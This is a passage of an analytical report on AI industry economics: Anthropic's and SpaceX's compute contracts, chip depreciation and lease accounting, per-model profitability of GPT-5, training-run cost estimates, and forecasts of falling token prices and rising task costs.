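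SpaceX's own cost is much lower, though higher than one estimate suggests. According to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing*, an earlier draft of the prospectus put the cost of building two clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt, and SpaceX could recover that cost from Anthropic's payments in under a month. That figure almost certainly leaves out the chips. Colossus 1 has over 220,000 chips on a little more than 300 megawatts, or roughly 730 per megawatt, which would cost about $29 million per megawatt at $40,000 per chip. Buying all 325,000 chips at that price would cost $13 billion, more than ten months of Anthropic's payments, not including electricity.

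SpaceX's later reports don't name Anthropic, but in its third-quarter report "Customer B" accounted for 34.5% of its $14.6 billion revenue, or about $5.03 billion. Bloomberg identified this customer as Anthropic, according to *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic reported $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the same quarter. If Bloomberg is right, SpaceX supplied nearly all of that compute, and the original rate, equal to $3.75 billion a quarter, was already out of date.

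By October the two companies had changed the terms, and Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX, at about $3.1 billion a month from December. Neither side can give notice until January 2027 on one agreement and March on the other. If Anthropic leaves as soon as it can, it will pay at most $18.6 billion for the six months from December to May. Either side can therefore cancel most of the $120.5 billion.

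### Anthropic's commitments

In its amended registration statement of 2 November, Anthropic reported about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Rijo. A second amendment on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion. Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, with the rest due through 2045 (EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026)).

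Other published totals are lower because they include fewer kinds of contract. *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives at least $475 billion for cloud purchases and up to $750 billion when chip leases are included. None of these totals includes the additional $125 billion to $150 billion that Anthropic expects to pay for capacity on Google's own chips, called TPUs. Anthropic leaves that estimate out of its table of commitments.

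It is less clear how much of the $895.4 billion Anthropic must pay whatever happens. The firmest part is $276.2 billion in minimum spending with three cloud companies: $121.3 billion with Google, $110.0 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft (Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, explains that even if Anthropic uses less than it expected, it can end these agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches them, although it can also cancel Microsoft capacity that never arrives.

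About $213.8 billion of the commitments can be terminated or depends on conditions, such as whether a supplier can raise money or get permits (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, Amended*). That leaves $681.6 billion, some of which may also be cancellable, since the filing doesn't make clear whether the $213.8 billion includes the later years of the SpaceX agreements. The unavoidable amount is therefore between $276 billion and about $682 billion. Nearly all the conditional money is due after September 2027, so the next year's payments are much more certain than the total.

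That bill gives outsiders a rare look at a lab's future costs. The $70.7 billion is 79% more than four times Anthropic's third-quarter compute expense, and slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue. To keep compute at 58 cents per dollar of revenue, Anthropic would need about $120 billion of revenue over those 12 months, though this is approximate because payments and expenses can fall in different periods. In June, according to Kahn, Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver, and many customers can cut their usage at short notice.

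### What one more token costs under a fixed contract

Anthropic signs contracts for compute 12 to 18 months before it arrives, so most of its compute bill on any given day is already fixed. The cost of an extra token then depends on whether the chips are busy. For example, if a lab must pay $2.50 an hour for each chip whether or not it uses it, and a busy chip produces 7.2 million tokens an hour, the chip cost at full use is about $0.35 per million tokens.

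| Situation | Cost of a chip-hour | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Extra work on idle chips | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Average over the year, with chips busy 60% of the time | $4.17 | $0.58 |
| Extra work when chips are full, on chips rented at SpaceX's June price | $5.27 | $0.73 |
| Extra work when chips are full, displacing a customer who pays $2.00 per million | $14.40 | $2.00 |

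Company accounts give only average costs, which don't show how costs vary with the time of day. One lab may make a profit selling tokens for 30 cents at night while another loses money selling them for 70 cents at the busiest hour.

The lab can stop paying the fixed cost when its contract ends, so before signing another it has to decide whether customers will pay enough to cover the full rent, including idle hours. A price that covers only the extra cost of using idle chips can therefore last until the contract ends, but it gives the lab no reason to renew.

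Anthropic's planning suggests that it expects its chips to be fully used most of the time. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it thinks possible, so that it can still pay if demand is low. If its forecasts are sound, demand should exceed the planned capacity in about nine cases out of ten, and Anthropic would then have to ration use or rent more chips at short notice. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the company's filing describes customer demand as consistently greater than its compute.

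### Who pays for the compute

When estimating what AI costs, it helps to separate the resource cost, meaning the chips, electricity and labour used up, from who pays it. Labs get a lot of help with their compute bills, and critics often call all of it subsidy.

Cloud credits change who pays for a lab's compute but don't change its resource cost. Calcbench describes Microsoft's investment in OpenAI as coming mainly through cloud computing resources. Suppose a cloud company gives a lab $1 billion of credits in return for shares, and providing that compute costs the cloud company $600 million. The resource cost is $600 million, the same as for any other customer. If the lab records the compute at its $1 billion face value, its accounts overstate the resource cost. If the lab receives free promotional credits and records nothing, its accounts understate the resource cost.

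Investment that returns as compute purchases works in much the same way. According to Zinner, Amazon bought about $5 billion of Anthropic's shares under an agreement signed in April 2026 and offered up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as the two companies reach milestones for compute capacity. Anthropic owes Amazon at least $110 billion for compute. Some of Amazon's money will come back as cloud revenue, but running the chips has a real resource cost even when little net cash changes hands.

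These deals make the contract price less reliable as evidence. A supplier that is also an investor could sell $12 billion of compute for $10 billion and, in exchange, get $7 billion of shares for $5 billion. The lab's accounts would then understate the cost of compute by $2 billion, and its founders would cover the difference by giving up more of the company. Loan terms can have the same effect. Amazon still holds $6.2 billion of loans to Anthropic, which it made interest-free because they were meant to convert into shares. At 6% interest, Anthropic would pay about $370 million a year on them.

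A discount on chips also mostly moves money from the chip maker to the lab. If a chip costs $10,000 to make and usually sells for $40,000, a lab that gets it for $30,000 saves $10,000, and the chip maker's profit falls by the same amount. Making the chip still takes the same silicon and labour. Using a chip that does more work for the same silicon and electricity does lower the resource cost. Google may benefit in both ways from its TPUs, since it avoids paying Nvidia's profit margin and the chips may suit its models better.

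Credit guarantees shift risk as well as cost. A special-purpose company bought TPUs and leases them to Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that this company has about $35 billion of debt, $29 billion of which is guaranteed by Broadcom, which helps Google make the chips. If the guarantee lowers the interest rate by two percentage points, it saves $580 million a year in interest. Broadcom's shareholders carry the risk that Anthropic stops paying. Forkast reports that a similar deal of about $36 billion is planned.

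Costs are hardest to see when an AI developer is part of a larger company. Alphabet, which owns Google, reports the cost of developing its general AI models together with other shared research in a group-level line. Meta combines most of its AI spending with the costs of its social networks. Advertising pays for much of the work at both companies. That funding doesn't change the resource cost per token, but a parent company can lower it by running search, advertising and research on the same chips, so that fewer sit idle.

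The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* describes Anthropic's payments as easing the losses of SpaceX's AI segment, which also pays for Grok. The segment's loss therefore now understates the cost of Grok by whatever SpaceX earns from Anthropic.

### How long a chip lasts

A company that owns its chips has to choose how many years to spread their price over, and that choice is the largest judgement in its compute cost. A $40,000 chip costs $13,333 a year over three years or $6,667 a year over six, which is $1.52 or $0.76 an hour if the chip is available around the clock. A company that owns a million such chips would report $13.3 billion or $6.7 billion of depreciation a year.

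Companies disagree about how long servers stay useful. At the start of 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of change in AI, and Meta lengthened its own assumption to five and a half. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused the big cloud companies of inflating their profits by assuming long lives for chips that Nvidia replaces with new models every two or three years. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia replied in a memo to analysts that its customers use lives of four to six years because older chips, including the A100 released in 2020, are still heavily used.

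An owner should keep running an old chip after a new model comes out, as long as its rent covers electricity, space and upkeep. The midpoint of Lee's range for long-term rents on the H100, a chip Nvidia launched in 2022, is a little over $2 an hour. If running costs are 50 cents an hour, an H100 rented all year at $2 earns about $13,100 after those costs, or nearly a third of a $40,000 purchase price. That makes it hard to justify writing the chip down to zero after three years.

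Rents can fall very fast, which also gives Burry's side some support. Short-term rents for the H100 were around $8 an hour in 2023 and around $2 by late 2024. A chip whose rent falls quickly loses most of its value early, even if it keeps working for six years. Suppose its earnings after running costs fall by 30% a year and total $40,000 over six years. Ignoring interest, its value drops each year by the amount it earns that year, so the largest losses come first.

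| Year | Depreciation over three years | Depreciation over six years | Loss of value if earnings fall 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $13,333 | $6,667 | $13,600 |
| 2 | $13,333 | $6,667 | $9,520 |
| 3 | $13,333 | $6,667 | $6,664 |
| 4 | 0 | $6,667 | $4,665 |
| 5 | 0 | $6,667 | $3,265 |
| 6 | 0 | $6,667 | $2,286 |

In this example the six-year life is correct, but the first year's cost is almost exactly what a three-year life would give. Accounts that spread the price equally over six years would report about half that cost. The error matters most for a company that is increasing its chip purchases quickly, because most of its chips are in their first two years. If a company bought the same number every year, the high cost of its new chips and the low cost of its old ones would balance out.

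The SpaceX contract is recent evidence that chips have long useful lives. Colossus 1 contains H100s as well as newer chips, and Anthropic pays an average of $5.27 per chip-hour for all of them. At that rate a chip brings in about $46,000 a year, more than its assumed purchase price. But the contract dates from a severe shortage, and either side will be able to end it in 2027. High rents in 2026 are good evidence that chips bought in 2023 or 2024 will last more than three years, but weaker evidence that chips bought in 2026 will still earn much in 2032, when they may face competition from many more chips.

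### From cloud bills to leases

Anthropic is starting to lease chips and buildings directly instead of buying only cloud services. Between the end of 2025 and June 2026, the value of leases it had signed but that had not yet started grew from about $50.2 billion to $321.4 billion, according to Global Data Center Hub. Anthropic has already committed to paying for these leases, but they add almost nothing to its reported expenses until they start, between 2026 and 2028.

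Once a lease starts, the reported cost depends on its type. Under American rules, a company spreads the total rent on an operating lease evenly over the term. For a five-year lease with five equal payments, that gives the same yearly expense as a cloud contract. The two differ when payments rise over time, as they do every year in Anthropic's 20-year power and data-centre agreements. If the first payment is $100 million and payments rise by a fixed 3% a year, the average over 20 years is $134 million. Anthropic would report that average every year, while paying $100 million in the first year and $175 million in the last.

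A finance lease works more like buying the equipment with a loan. A lease usually counts as one if it covers most of the equipment's useful life, or if the payments add up to nearly the equipment's full value. Anthropic's equipment leases from Broadcom run for five years, most of the life of a chip that lasts six, so they could well qualify.

Suppose the lab pays $1 billion at the end of each of five years, and the interest rate is 8%. The payments are worth $3.99 billion at the start, so the lab records an asset of that amount and amortises it by $0.80 billion a year. It also records interest of $0.32 billion in the first year, falling to $0.07 billion in the fifth. The total cost is still $5 billion, but the lab reports $1.12 billion of it in the first year and $0.87 billion in the last.

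Interest also appears below the operating result. A lab that replaced a $1 billion cloud bill with this lease would report $0.80 billion of compute expense. Anthropic's measure of compute efficiency, revenue divided by compute expense, would rise by a quarter even if the chips and their workload stayed the same. Operating cash flow would improve too, because American rules treat the principal portion of each payment as financing. In the first year, $0.68 billion of the $1 billion payment would be excluded from operating cash flow.

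## Spreading development cost over a model's life

Accountants spread the cost of a leased chip over the years a lab uses it, but American rules make the lab expense most research immediately, because nobody can show at the time that the research will lead to a product. The cost of developing a model therefore counts against sales of older models. By the time the new model earns money, the lab is subtracting the cost of developing its successor from that revenue, so the lab's annual loss doesn't show whether any one model earned back its development cost.

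To find out, analysts try to build a profit and loss account for a single model:

model's result = revenue while on sale − serving cost − other running costs − development cost

Deciding what belongs in each term is the hard part. Labs report revenue for the whole company, and a ChatGPT subscriber may use several models in a day. A model can stay on the price list for years after most customers have left it, so the end of its life is partly a matter of choice. Labs also reuse data, software and ideas from one model in the next, and some of their experiments produce nothing useful.

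Even when a model's revenue is known, how much of it to credit to the model's development is debatable. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released, most of its users came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Crediting the new model with everything those users pay overstates what Anthropic gained by developing it.

### The account for GPT-5

Sevilla and colleagues treated everything OpenAI sold while GPT-5 was its flagship as one bundle, including GPT-5.1, the older GPT-4o and all of ChatGPT, to avoid dividing revenue between models. Their analysis covers the period from 7 August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, to 11 December, when GPT-5.2 replaced it. They stopped there because GPT-5.2 apparently has a new architecture and may not share GPT-5's base model.

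| August to December 2025 | $ billion | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 6 | About $1.5 billion a month for four months |
| Inference compute | 4 | The period's share of 2025 inference, in proportion to revenue |
| Staff | 1 | 40% of all pay, including shares |
| Sales and marketing | 0.5 | 2024 spending, scaled up with revenue |
| Legal, office and administration | 0.2 | 2024 spending, scaled up |
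| Result before research and development | About 0 | |
| Research and development, April to August | 5 | All of OpenAI's spending in those months |

Gross profit is about $2 billion, or 30% of revenue. The inference cost is based on the 33% adjusted margin for all of 2025, which assumes that inference took the same share of revenue every month.

The staff figure is also uncertain. Salaries and benefits for the people running the models make up only about $0.2 billion of it, and the other $1 billion is pay in shares. Sevilla and colleagues assigned 40% of pay to running models because inference took about 40% of OpenAI's compute, and they call this assumption a best guess.

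They tested these assumptions by drawing thousands of combinations of plausible values. The gross margin was between 25% and 45% in nine cases out of ten. The operating margin before research was between −30% and 10%, with a middle value of −5%. They left out the roughly 20% of revenue that OpenAI paid Microsoft because they saw it as a way of dividing profit between two companies, not a cost of running models. Including it would add about $1.2 billion in costs and turn break-even into a clear loss.

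Sevilla and colleagues estimated that OpenAI spent $15 billion on research in 2025, made up of $8.3 billion for compute, $4.6 billion for pay, $1 billion for data and about $1 billion for other computing and office costs. They assumed that work on GPT-5 began after OpenAI released o3 on 16 April, and counted all research spending from then until GPT-5's release as its development cost. That gave about $5 billion, against $2 billion of gross profit, so they concluded that GPT-5 did not recover its development cost while it was the flagship.

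OpenAI's audited research spending for 2025 was $19.2 billion, well above the $15 billion estimate. But the $5 billion figure is based on 35% of that year's research spending falling between 16 April and 7 August, which looks too high. If spending grew steadily at the estimate's 2.3-fold annual rate, those 113 days would account for about 29% of it. Taking 29% of the audited figure gives $5.5 billion, so the two corrections nearly cancel.

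The account's running costs other than inference are also consistent with OpenAI's spending. The three costs total $1.9 billion before rounding. OpenAI spent $7.3 billion on selling and administration in 2025, of which about $3.5 billion may have been compute for free users. Excluding that compute, the GPT-5 period's share is about $1.8 billion.

The larger uncertainty is which research costs to assign to GPT-5. GPT-5 probably drew on o1 and o3, whose development costs this estimate excludes, but some of OpenAI's work that summer was for later models. If only 40% of the $5 billion was for GPT-5, the bundle's gross profit equaled its research cost.

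Including GPT-5.2 in the account raises the share of development cost recovered from 40% to at most 57%. The model added about $2 billion in gross profit in its first three months as the default, and Sevilla and colleagues put the cost of developing the whole family at more than $7 billion. They thought three more months of sales might recover the rest if the true cost was close to $7 billion. At February's gross profit of $700 million a month, it would take a little over four months.

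They don't conclude that GPT-5 was a bad investment. A model that loses money can still attract customers and investors, and the research behind it can feed into a successor that earns far more.

### Why every model might pay while the company loses

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has made the best-known case that a lab can lose money even though its models are profitable. On the podcast Cheeky Pint in August 2025, he described an imaginary lab that trains a model for $100 million in 2023 and earns $200 million from it in 2024. In 2024 the lab also spends $1 billion training a second model. That model earns $2 billion in 2025, while the lab spends $10 billion on a third.

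| Year | Revenue from last year's model | Training the next model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0 | $0.1 billion | −$0.1 billion |
| 2024 | $0.2 billion | $1 billion | −$0.8 billion |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |

The company's losses grow roughly tenfold a year, even though each finished model has earned twice what it cost. Amodei compared each model to a separate company, with the lab starting a new, much more expensive one every year.

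The argument turns on two ratios. Let *D* be the cost of developing a model, *r* the gross profit it earns over its life as a multiple of *D*, and *k* the cost of its successor as a multiple of *D*. Then

model's result = (*r* − 1) × *D*

company's result in the year the model is on sale = (*r* − *k*) × *D*

If *r* is between 1 and *k*, every model makes a profit and the company still loses money. In Amodei's example *r* is 2 and *k* is 10, but *r* is 2 only because the example ignores serving cost, as Amodei acknowledged. At OpenAI's 33% margin, $200 million of revenue leaves $66 million to cover a training cost of $100 million. A model whose revenue is twice its training cost makes a profit only if its gross margin is above 50%.

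Amodei gave a version with serving costs on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. In his example, a model costs $1 billion to train and $1 billion to serve, and brings in $4 billion. It makes $2 billion overall while the lab spends $10 billion on the next model, and *r* is 3. For GPT-5, the figures that Sevilla and colleagues found give an *r* of 0.4, so both the model and the company lost money.

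Amodei stressed that these numbers were invented. John Collison, the host of Cheeky Pint, suggested that models pay back their cost in nine to twelve months. Amodei declined to make a specific claim and said only that the business looked "very viable" model by model.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel objected that a lab can't stop developing models and collect the profit, because it would earn its margin for perhaps two months before rivals caught up. *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, a blog post on the Cheeky Pint interview, makes the same point about open-weight models, which would soon offer the same ability at a much lower price. If they are right, part of the spending on each new model serves to keep existing customers, which makes it more like maintenance than investment in growth, and an account for one model leaves it out.

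Amodei answered that training budgets can't keep multiplying. Compute was growing about threefold a year, and no economy grows that fast, so at some point a new model will cost roughly what the last one did. Then *k* is close to 1, and the company is profitable whenever its models are. Patel replied that the margin would still depend on continual progress. Amodei disagreed, and expected a few labs with somewhat different models to keep a moderate margin, as the big cloud companies do.

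The multiple *k* is already lower than in the examples. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. That total includes serving, so the ratio is only a rough guide to *k*. If *k* is about 3, a lab whose models each returned three times their cost would break even.

Amodei also argued that a lab's profit in a given year depends mostly on how well it predicted demand. Suppose a lab has bought $100 billion of compute and plans to use half of it to serve customers, which would support $150 billion of revenue. Ignoring staff and other costs, it would make a $50 billion profit. If serving customers takes only $30 billion of compute, revenue is $90 billion and the lab loses $10 billion, though it has more compute for research than planned. If serving takes $70 billion, the lab makes $110 billion but has less compute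 for research than planned.

In general, a lab's revenue covers its compute bill when its gross margin is larger than the share of its compute that goes to research. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that research took about 49% of OpenAI's compute in 2025 and that the company's gross margin was 33%.

Anthropic's 2026 results fit this account. Williams (2026) notes in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* that the company's first operating profit came in the second quarter, when sales outgrew the compute it had ordered. Its adjusted margin fell once it had to rent more compute at short notice. One good or bad quarter is therefore weak evidence about whether models earn back their development cost.

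### How long a model earns

Suppose a model cost $3 billion to develop and earns $400 million a month after serving costs. It recovers $1.6 billion, or 53% of its development cost, in four months and $4.8 billion, or 160%, in twelve. The result depends as much on which research spending is counted in the development cost as on how long the model earns revenue.

| Development cost charged to the model | Recovered in 4 months | In 8 months | In 12 months |
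|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5 billion | 107% | 213% | 320% |
| $3 billion | 53% | 107% | 160% |
| $6 billion | 27% | 53% | 80% |

An analyst who counts only the cost of work aimed directly at this model might use the top row. One who also counts a share of failed experiments and general research might use the bottom row and find that the model does not earn back its development cost within a year.

The table assumes steady earnings. If monthly earnings instead started at $400 million and fell by 15% every month as rivals appeared, they would add up to only $2.7 billion however long the lab sold the model, so the lab would not recover $3 billion.

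Models seem to have short lives. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. Older models may still earn money, though. The share is high partly because a fast-growing company earns most of its revenue from whatever it sold last. Many customers also move to the same lab's newer version, which reuses much of the earlier research. An account for a single version then looks too pessimistic, because it charges the shared research to a model that lasted a few months. An account for the whole family has to include the cost of every update.

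Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026 support Amodei's argument much better than GPT-5 does. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, estimates that serving took less than a third of the period's $8.9 billion compute bill, down from 40% in 2025. Serving would then have cost at most $3 billion, or 18 cents per dollar of revenue. The 85% margin in Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* would be consistent with this if it counts only the compute used for serving.

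If serving cost $3 billion and cloud marketplaces took the 8 cents per dollar assumed earlier, Anthropic had about $12 billion left from its sales in the first half of 2026. In all of 2025 it spent about $10 billion on everything except serving. So even if an analyst charged that whole year's research, staff and marketing to the models sold in the next six months, the $12 billion would have covered it. The comparison overstates the models' profitability somewhat, because it leaves out selling costs in 2026 and any research early that year on models that Anthropic released soon afterwards. It also depends on the estimate of serving costs.

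Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis described a similar change on the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026. Patel estimated that compute costs $10 million to $15 million per megawatt of chip capacity and that Anthropic earns up to $50 million per megawatt, which implies that in the best case serving costs 20% to 30% of revenue. Patel also said that OpenAI had lost money serving GPT-4 on older Nvidia chips, and that labs now spend the surplus from serving on training. If Patel is right, *r* has risen a good deal since 2023, and GPT-5's value of 0.4 may already be out of date.

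### What a training run costs

Development cost includes the final training run, whose cost outsiders usually estimate in one of two ways. They can multiply the chip-hours by a rental price, or add up the hardware value and electricity that the run used. A run on 50,000 chips for 120 days, for example, uses 144 million chip-hours. We assume that a chip costs $40,000, lasts four years and draws 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, and that electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

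| Measure | Cost |
|---|---|
| Buying all the chips | $2 billion |
| Renting them at $2 an hour | $288 million |
| Depreciation and electricity during the run | $180 million |

The rental figure is 60% higher than the ownership figure because it includes the cloud company's margin, idle time and other expenses. If the chips were new and lost value as quickly as in the earlier example of falling rents, owning them would cost about $240 million, much closer to the rental figure.

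In 2024, Cottier and colleagues used the ownership method for their main estimates, including the $40 million for GPT-4's final run, and added staff costs for a few models. Epoch AI later used rental costs to estimate OpenAI's 2024 runs, because OpenAI rented nearly all its compute from cloud companies.

For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI's high estimates of chips, days and rent gave the $1.2 billion mentioned earlier. Its low estimates, 40,000 chips for 90 days at $1.50 an hour, give $130 million. Either extreme is unlikely because all three guesses would have to be off in the same direction. Middle values give about $390 million, and Du uses $340 million.

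When nobody knows the number of chips, analysts start from the amount of arithmetic. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use

cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation here means the share of a chip's peak speed that the training run achieves. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for the main training stage. They assume lower utilisation for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from graded attempts at tasks, because the model spends much of that stage writing answers.

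DeepSeek-V3 is a useful test of the formula because DeepSeek published its chip-hours. Du puts the run at 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, and Denain and Wu give the chip's peak speed as 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the low precision DeepSeek mostly used. With rents of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, the formula gives $2.6 million to $12.1 million. DeepSeek's own figure of $5.576 million is well inside that range, and its chip-hours imply a utilisation of about 22%. An outsider who knew only the operation count could therefore be wrong by a factor of about two in either direction.

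### Experiments, final runs and serving

Final training runs were a small part of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. Epoch AI used press reports to put that spending at $1.8 billion for inference and, after adjusting for amortised research, $5 billion for research and training. It then estimated the cost of each final run behind the models OpenAI released or announced from the end of March 2024 to the end of March 2025, including GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and the video model Sora Turbo.

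| OpenAI's compute in 2024 | $ billion | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Serving | 1.8 | About a quarter |
| Final runs of released models | 0.5 | About 7% |
| Experiments, unreleased models and other research | 4.5 | About two thirds |

The totals come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. These totals presumably leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. Epoch AI estimated the split between final runs and everything else. That estimate is uncertain partly because OpenAI hasn't said how much compute its o-series reasoning models needed on top of the models they started from.

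Other labs show the same pattern. Denain and Wu compared OpenAI with the two Chinese labs that listed in Hong Kong, whose prospectuses give their research compute. They matched each lab's spending with the models it released about a quarter later, because labs pay for development months before a release.

| Lab | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
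| Zhipu (Z.ai) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one product, the video model Hailuo 02, whose final training run could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, the share is about 12%. That figure is too low because the total still includes research on Hailuo. Zhipu's share may be too high, since its disclosed figure covers only the compute it bought from other companies.

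These are shares of spending. Chips tend to sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, because of failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending.

The cost of final training runs can fall while the total cost of development rises, so looking only at final runs can be misleading. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total, including experiments. OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

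DeepSeek's $5.6 million also covers only the final training run. If that run took between 9.6% and 22.6% of its research compute, as at the three labs, the compute behind V3 cost $25 million to $58 million. That excludes researchers' pay and data, which together with other non-compute costs made up nearly half of OpenAI's research spending in 2025. The $5.6 million also leaves out the cost of buying the chips. If the run took two months, it needed about 1,900 of them, which would cost $76 million at $40,000 each.

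Comparisons between DeepSeek and American labs are misleading when they count different costs for each side. OpenAI's $5 billion of research compute is about 900 times DeepSeek's $5.6 million, which covers only a final training run. The 63-fold gap that Du cites compares final runs alone, at $5.4 million for DeepSeek-V3 and $340 million for GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5's run also used 115 times as many operations, so DeepSeek paid nearly twice as much per operation.

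Du attributes the gap to DeepSeek's more efficient design. Design may explain some of it, but a smaller model needs fewer operations to train whatever its design, so the operation counts alone can't separate the effect of efficiency from that of size.

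## Forecasting diffusion from inferred costs

Diffusion is the spread of a capability beyond the lab that first had it. It happens as falling prices give more users access and as other developers learn to build models with the same capability. Over several years, prices depend mostly on serving cost, because few sellers can lose money on every token for that long. The spread to other developers depends on reproduction cost, which is what they must spend to match the capability. Either cost can fall without the other. For example, a lab can halve its price without making its model easier to copy, and a rival can copy a model that is still expensive to run.

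When a follower publishes its model's weights, any host can sell the capability, and the price drops towards what the cheapest host needs to charge. Some users won't need a host because they can run the model themselves. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the group's findings, models that fit on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less.

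### From a price trend to a date

If a price halves every *h* years, a fall by a factor of *F* takes

time = *h* × log₂(*F*)

A tenfold fall takes 3.32 halvings, which is 3.7 years at the 1.10-year half-life that Du found for cheap models and 5.1 years at the 1.55-year half-life for mid-priced ones. Trends that hold quality constant give much earlier dates.

| Trend | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|
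| Du, middle tier | 5.1 years |
| Du, economy tier | 3.7 years |
| Epoch AI, slowest benchmark (9-fold a year) | 13 months |
| Demirer and colleagues, GPT-4's class (1,000-fold in two years) | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, fastest benchmark (900-fold a year) | 4 months |

Du's trends are useful for forecasting what a typical model will cost in 2030. Forecasting when today's best coding ability will cost a tenth as much requires a trend that holds quality constant. The fastest of these trends can't continue for long. If costs fell 900-fold a year, a job that costs $10 today would cost about a thousandth of a cent in two years.

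### Shrinking margins and ending subsidies

The easiest mistake is to read a shrinking margin as a falling cost. A price is the serving cost divided by one minus the gross margin, so

new price ÷ old price = (new cost ÷ old cost) × (1 − old margin) ÷ (1 − new margin)

If the margin falls from 80% to 40% at unchanged cost, the price falls threefold. This cut can't be repeated, because from 40% the seller can lower the price by at most another factor of 1.67 before it loses money.

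Suppose a token price falls from $10 to $1 in two years while the margin falls from 80% to 40%. The serving cost has then fallen from $2 to $0.60, or 3.3-fold. A forecaster who extrapolates the price expects $0.10 after two more years. If the cost keeps falling at the same rate, it will be $0.18 by then, and the price will be $0.30 at a 40% margin. A seller charging $0.10 at that point would lose money, and at a 40% margin the price would take almost four years to fall from $1 to $0.10.

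Forecasts based on short price histories are the most likely to mislead. OpenAI cut o3's price fivefold two months after launch, probably mostly by reducing its margin. If the price kept falling at that rate for a year, it would drop more than 15,000-fold.

Margins can also rise, in which case prices understate the fall in cost. Anthropic seems to be an example, since its inference costs apparently fell from about 60% of revenue in 2025 to at most 48% in the second quarter of 2026. If its average price per token had stayed the same, its cost per token would have fallen by at least a fifth.

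The reverse case is a seller that charges less than its serving cost and then stops. If it charged half its cost, the price doubles. This rise also happens only once, so it delays a price forecast without changing the long-run trend. The delay is the half-life of the cost times log₂ of the price rise, so with a half-life of 1.10 years, a doubling sets users back 1.10 years. Pylon, whose bill was due to rise 3.5-fold when it moved to metered use, would wait about two years for its bill to return to the old level. At the 9-fold annual fall in price for constant quality, it would wait seven months. These estimates are rough because they use price trends in place of cost trends.

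A constant price can hide a fall in cost. If a lab's serving cost falls from $2 to $1 while it charges $1 throughout, its subsidy disappears, but a price chart shows no progress.

A closed lab that raises its prices also risks losing customers to open-weight models, whose hosts will keep selling at close to cost. Subsidies therefore matter most for abilities that only closed models have, and for heavy automated use, which flat fees had made very cheap.

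### Cheaper tokens, dearer tasks

People buy finished work, and its cost is

cost per completed task = tokens per attempt × average price per token ÷ success rate

The first term has been growing quickly. *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running frontier-level models on a set of benchmarks rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, even though prices per token generally fell. For example, if the price per token falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as many tokens, setting a new record costs ten times as much as setting the old one.

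Part of the growth comes from reasoning and part from agents taking on longer jobs. Agents resend their history at every step, so without any trimming, a job with twice as many steps would use about four times as many input tokens. In practice the growth is slower. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, compared the tokens agents needed with the time the same tasks would take a skilled person. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, an hour's work took millions and a week's work took billions. A task that would take a person ten times as long needed between five and ten times as many tokens.

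After a tenfold fall in price, the money that used to buy an hour's work buys a job of 10 to 27 hours, if the model can do it. Users may well take the longer job and spend as much as before. Models can also complete longer tasks when they have larger token budgets. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, the length of cyber task that the best models could complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours to about 14.

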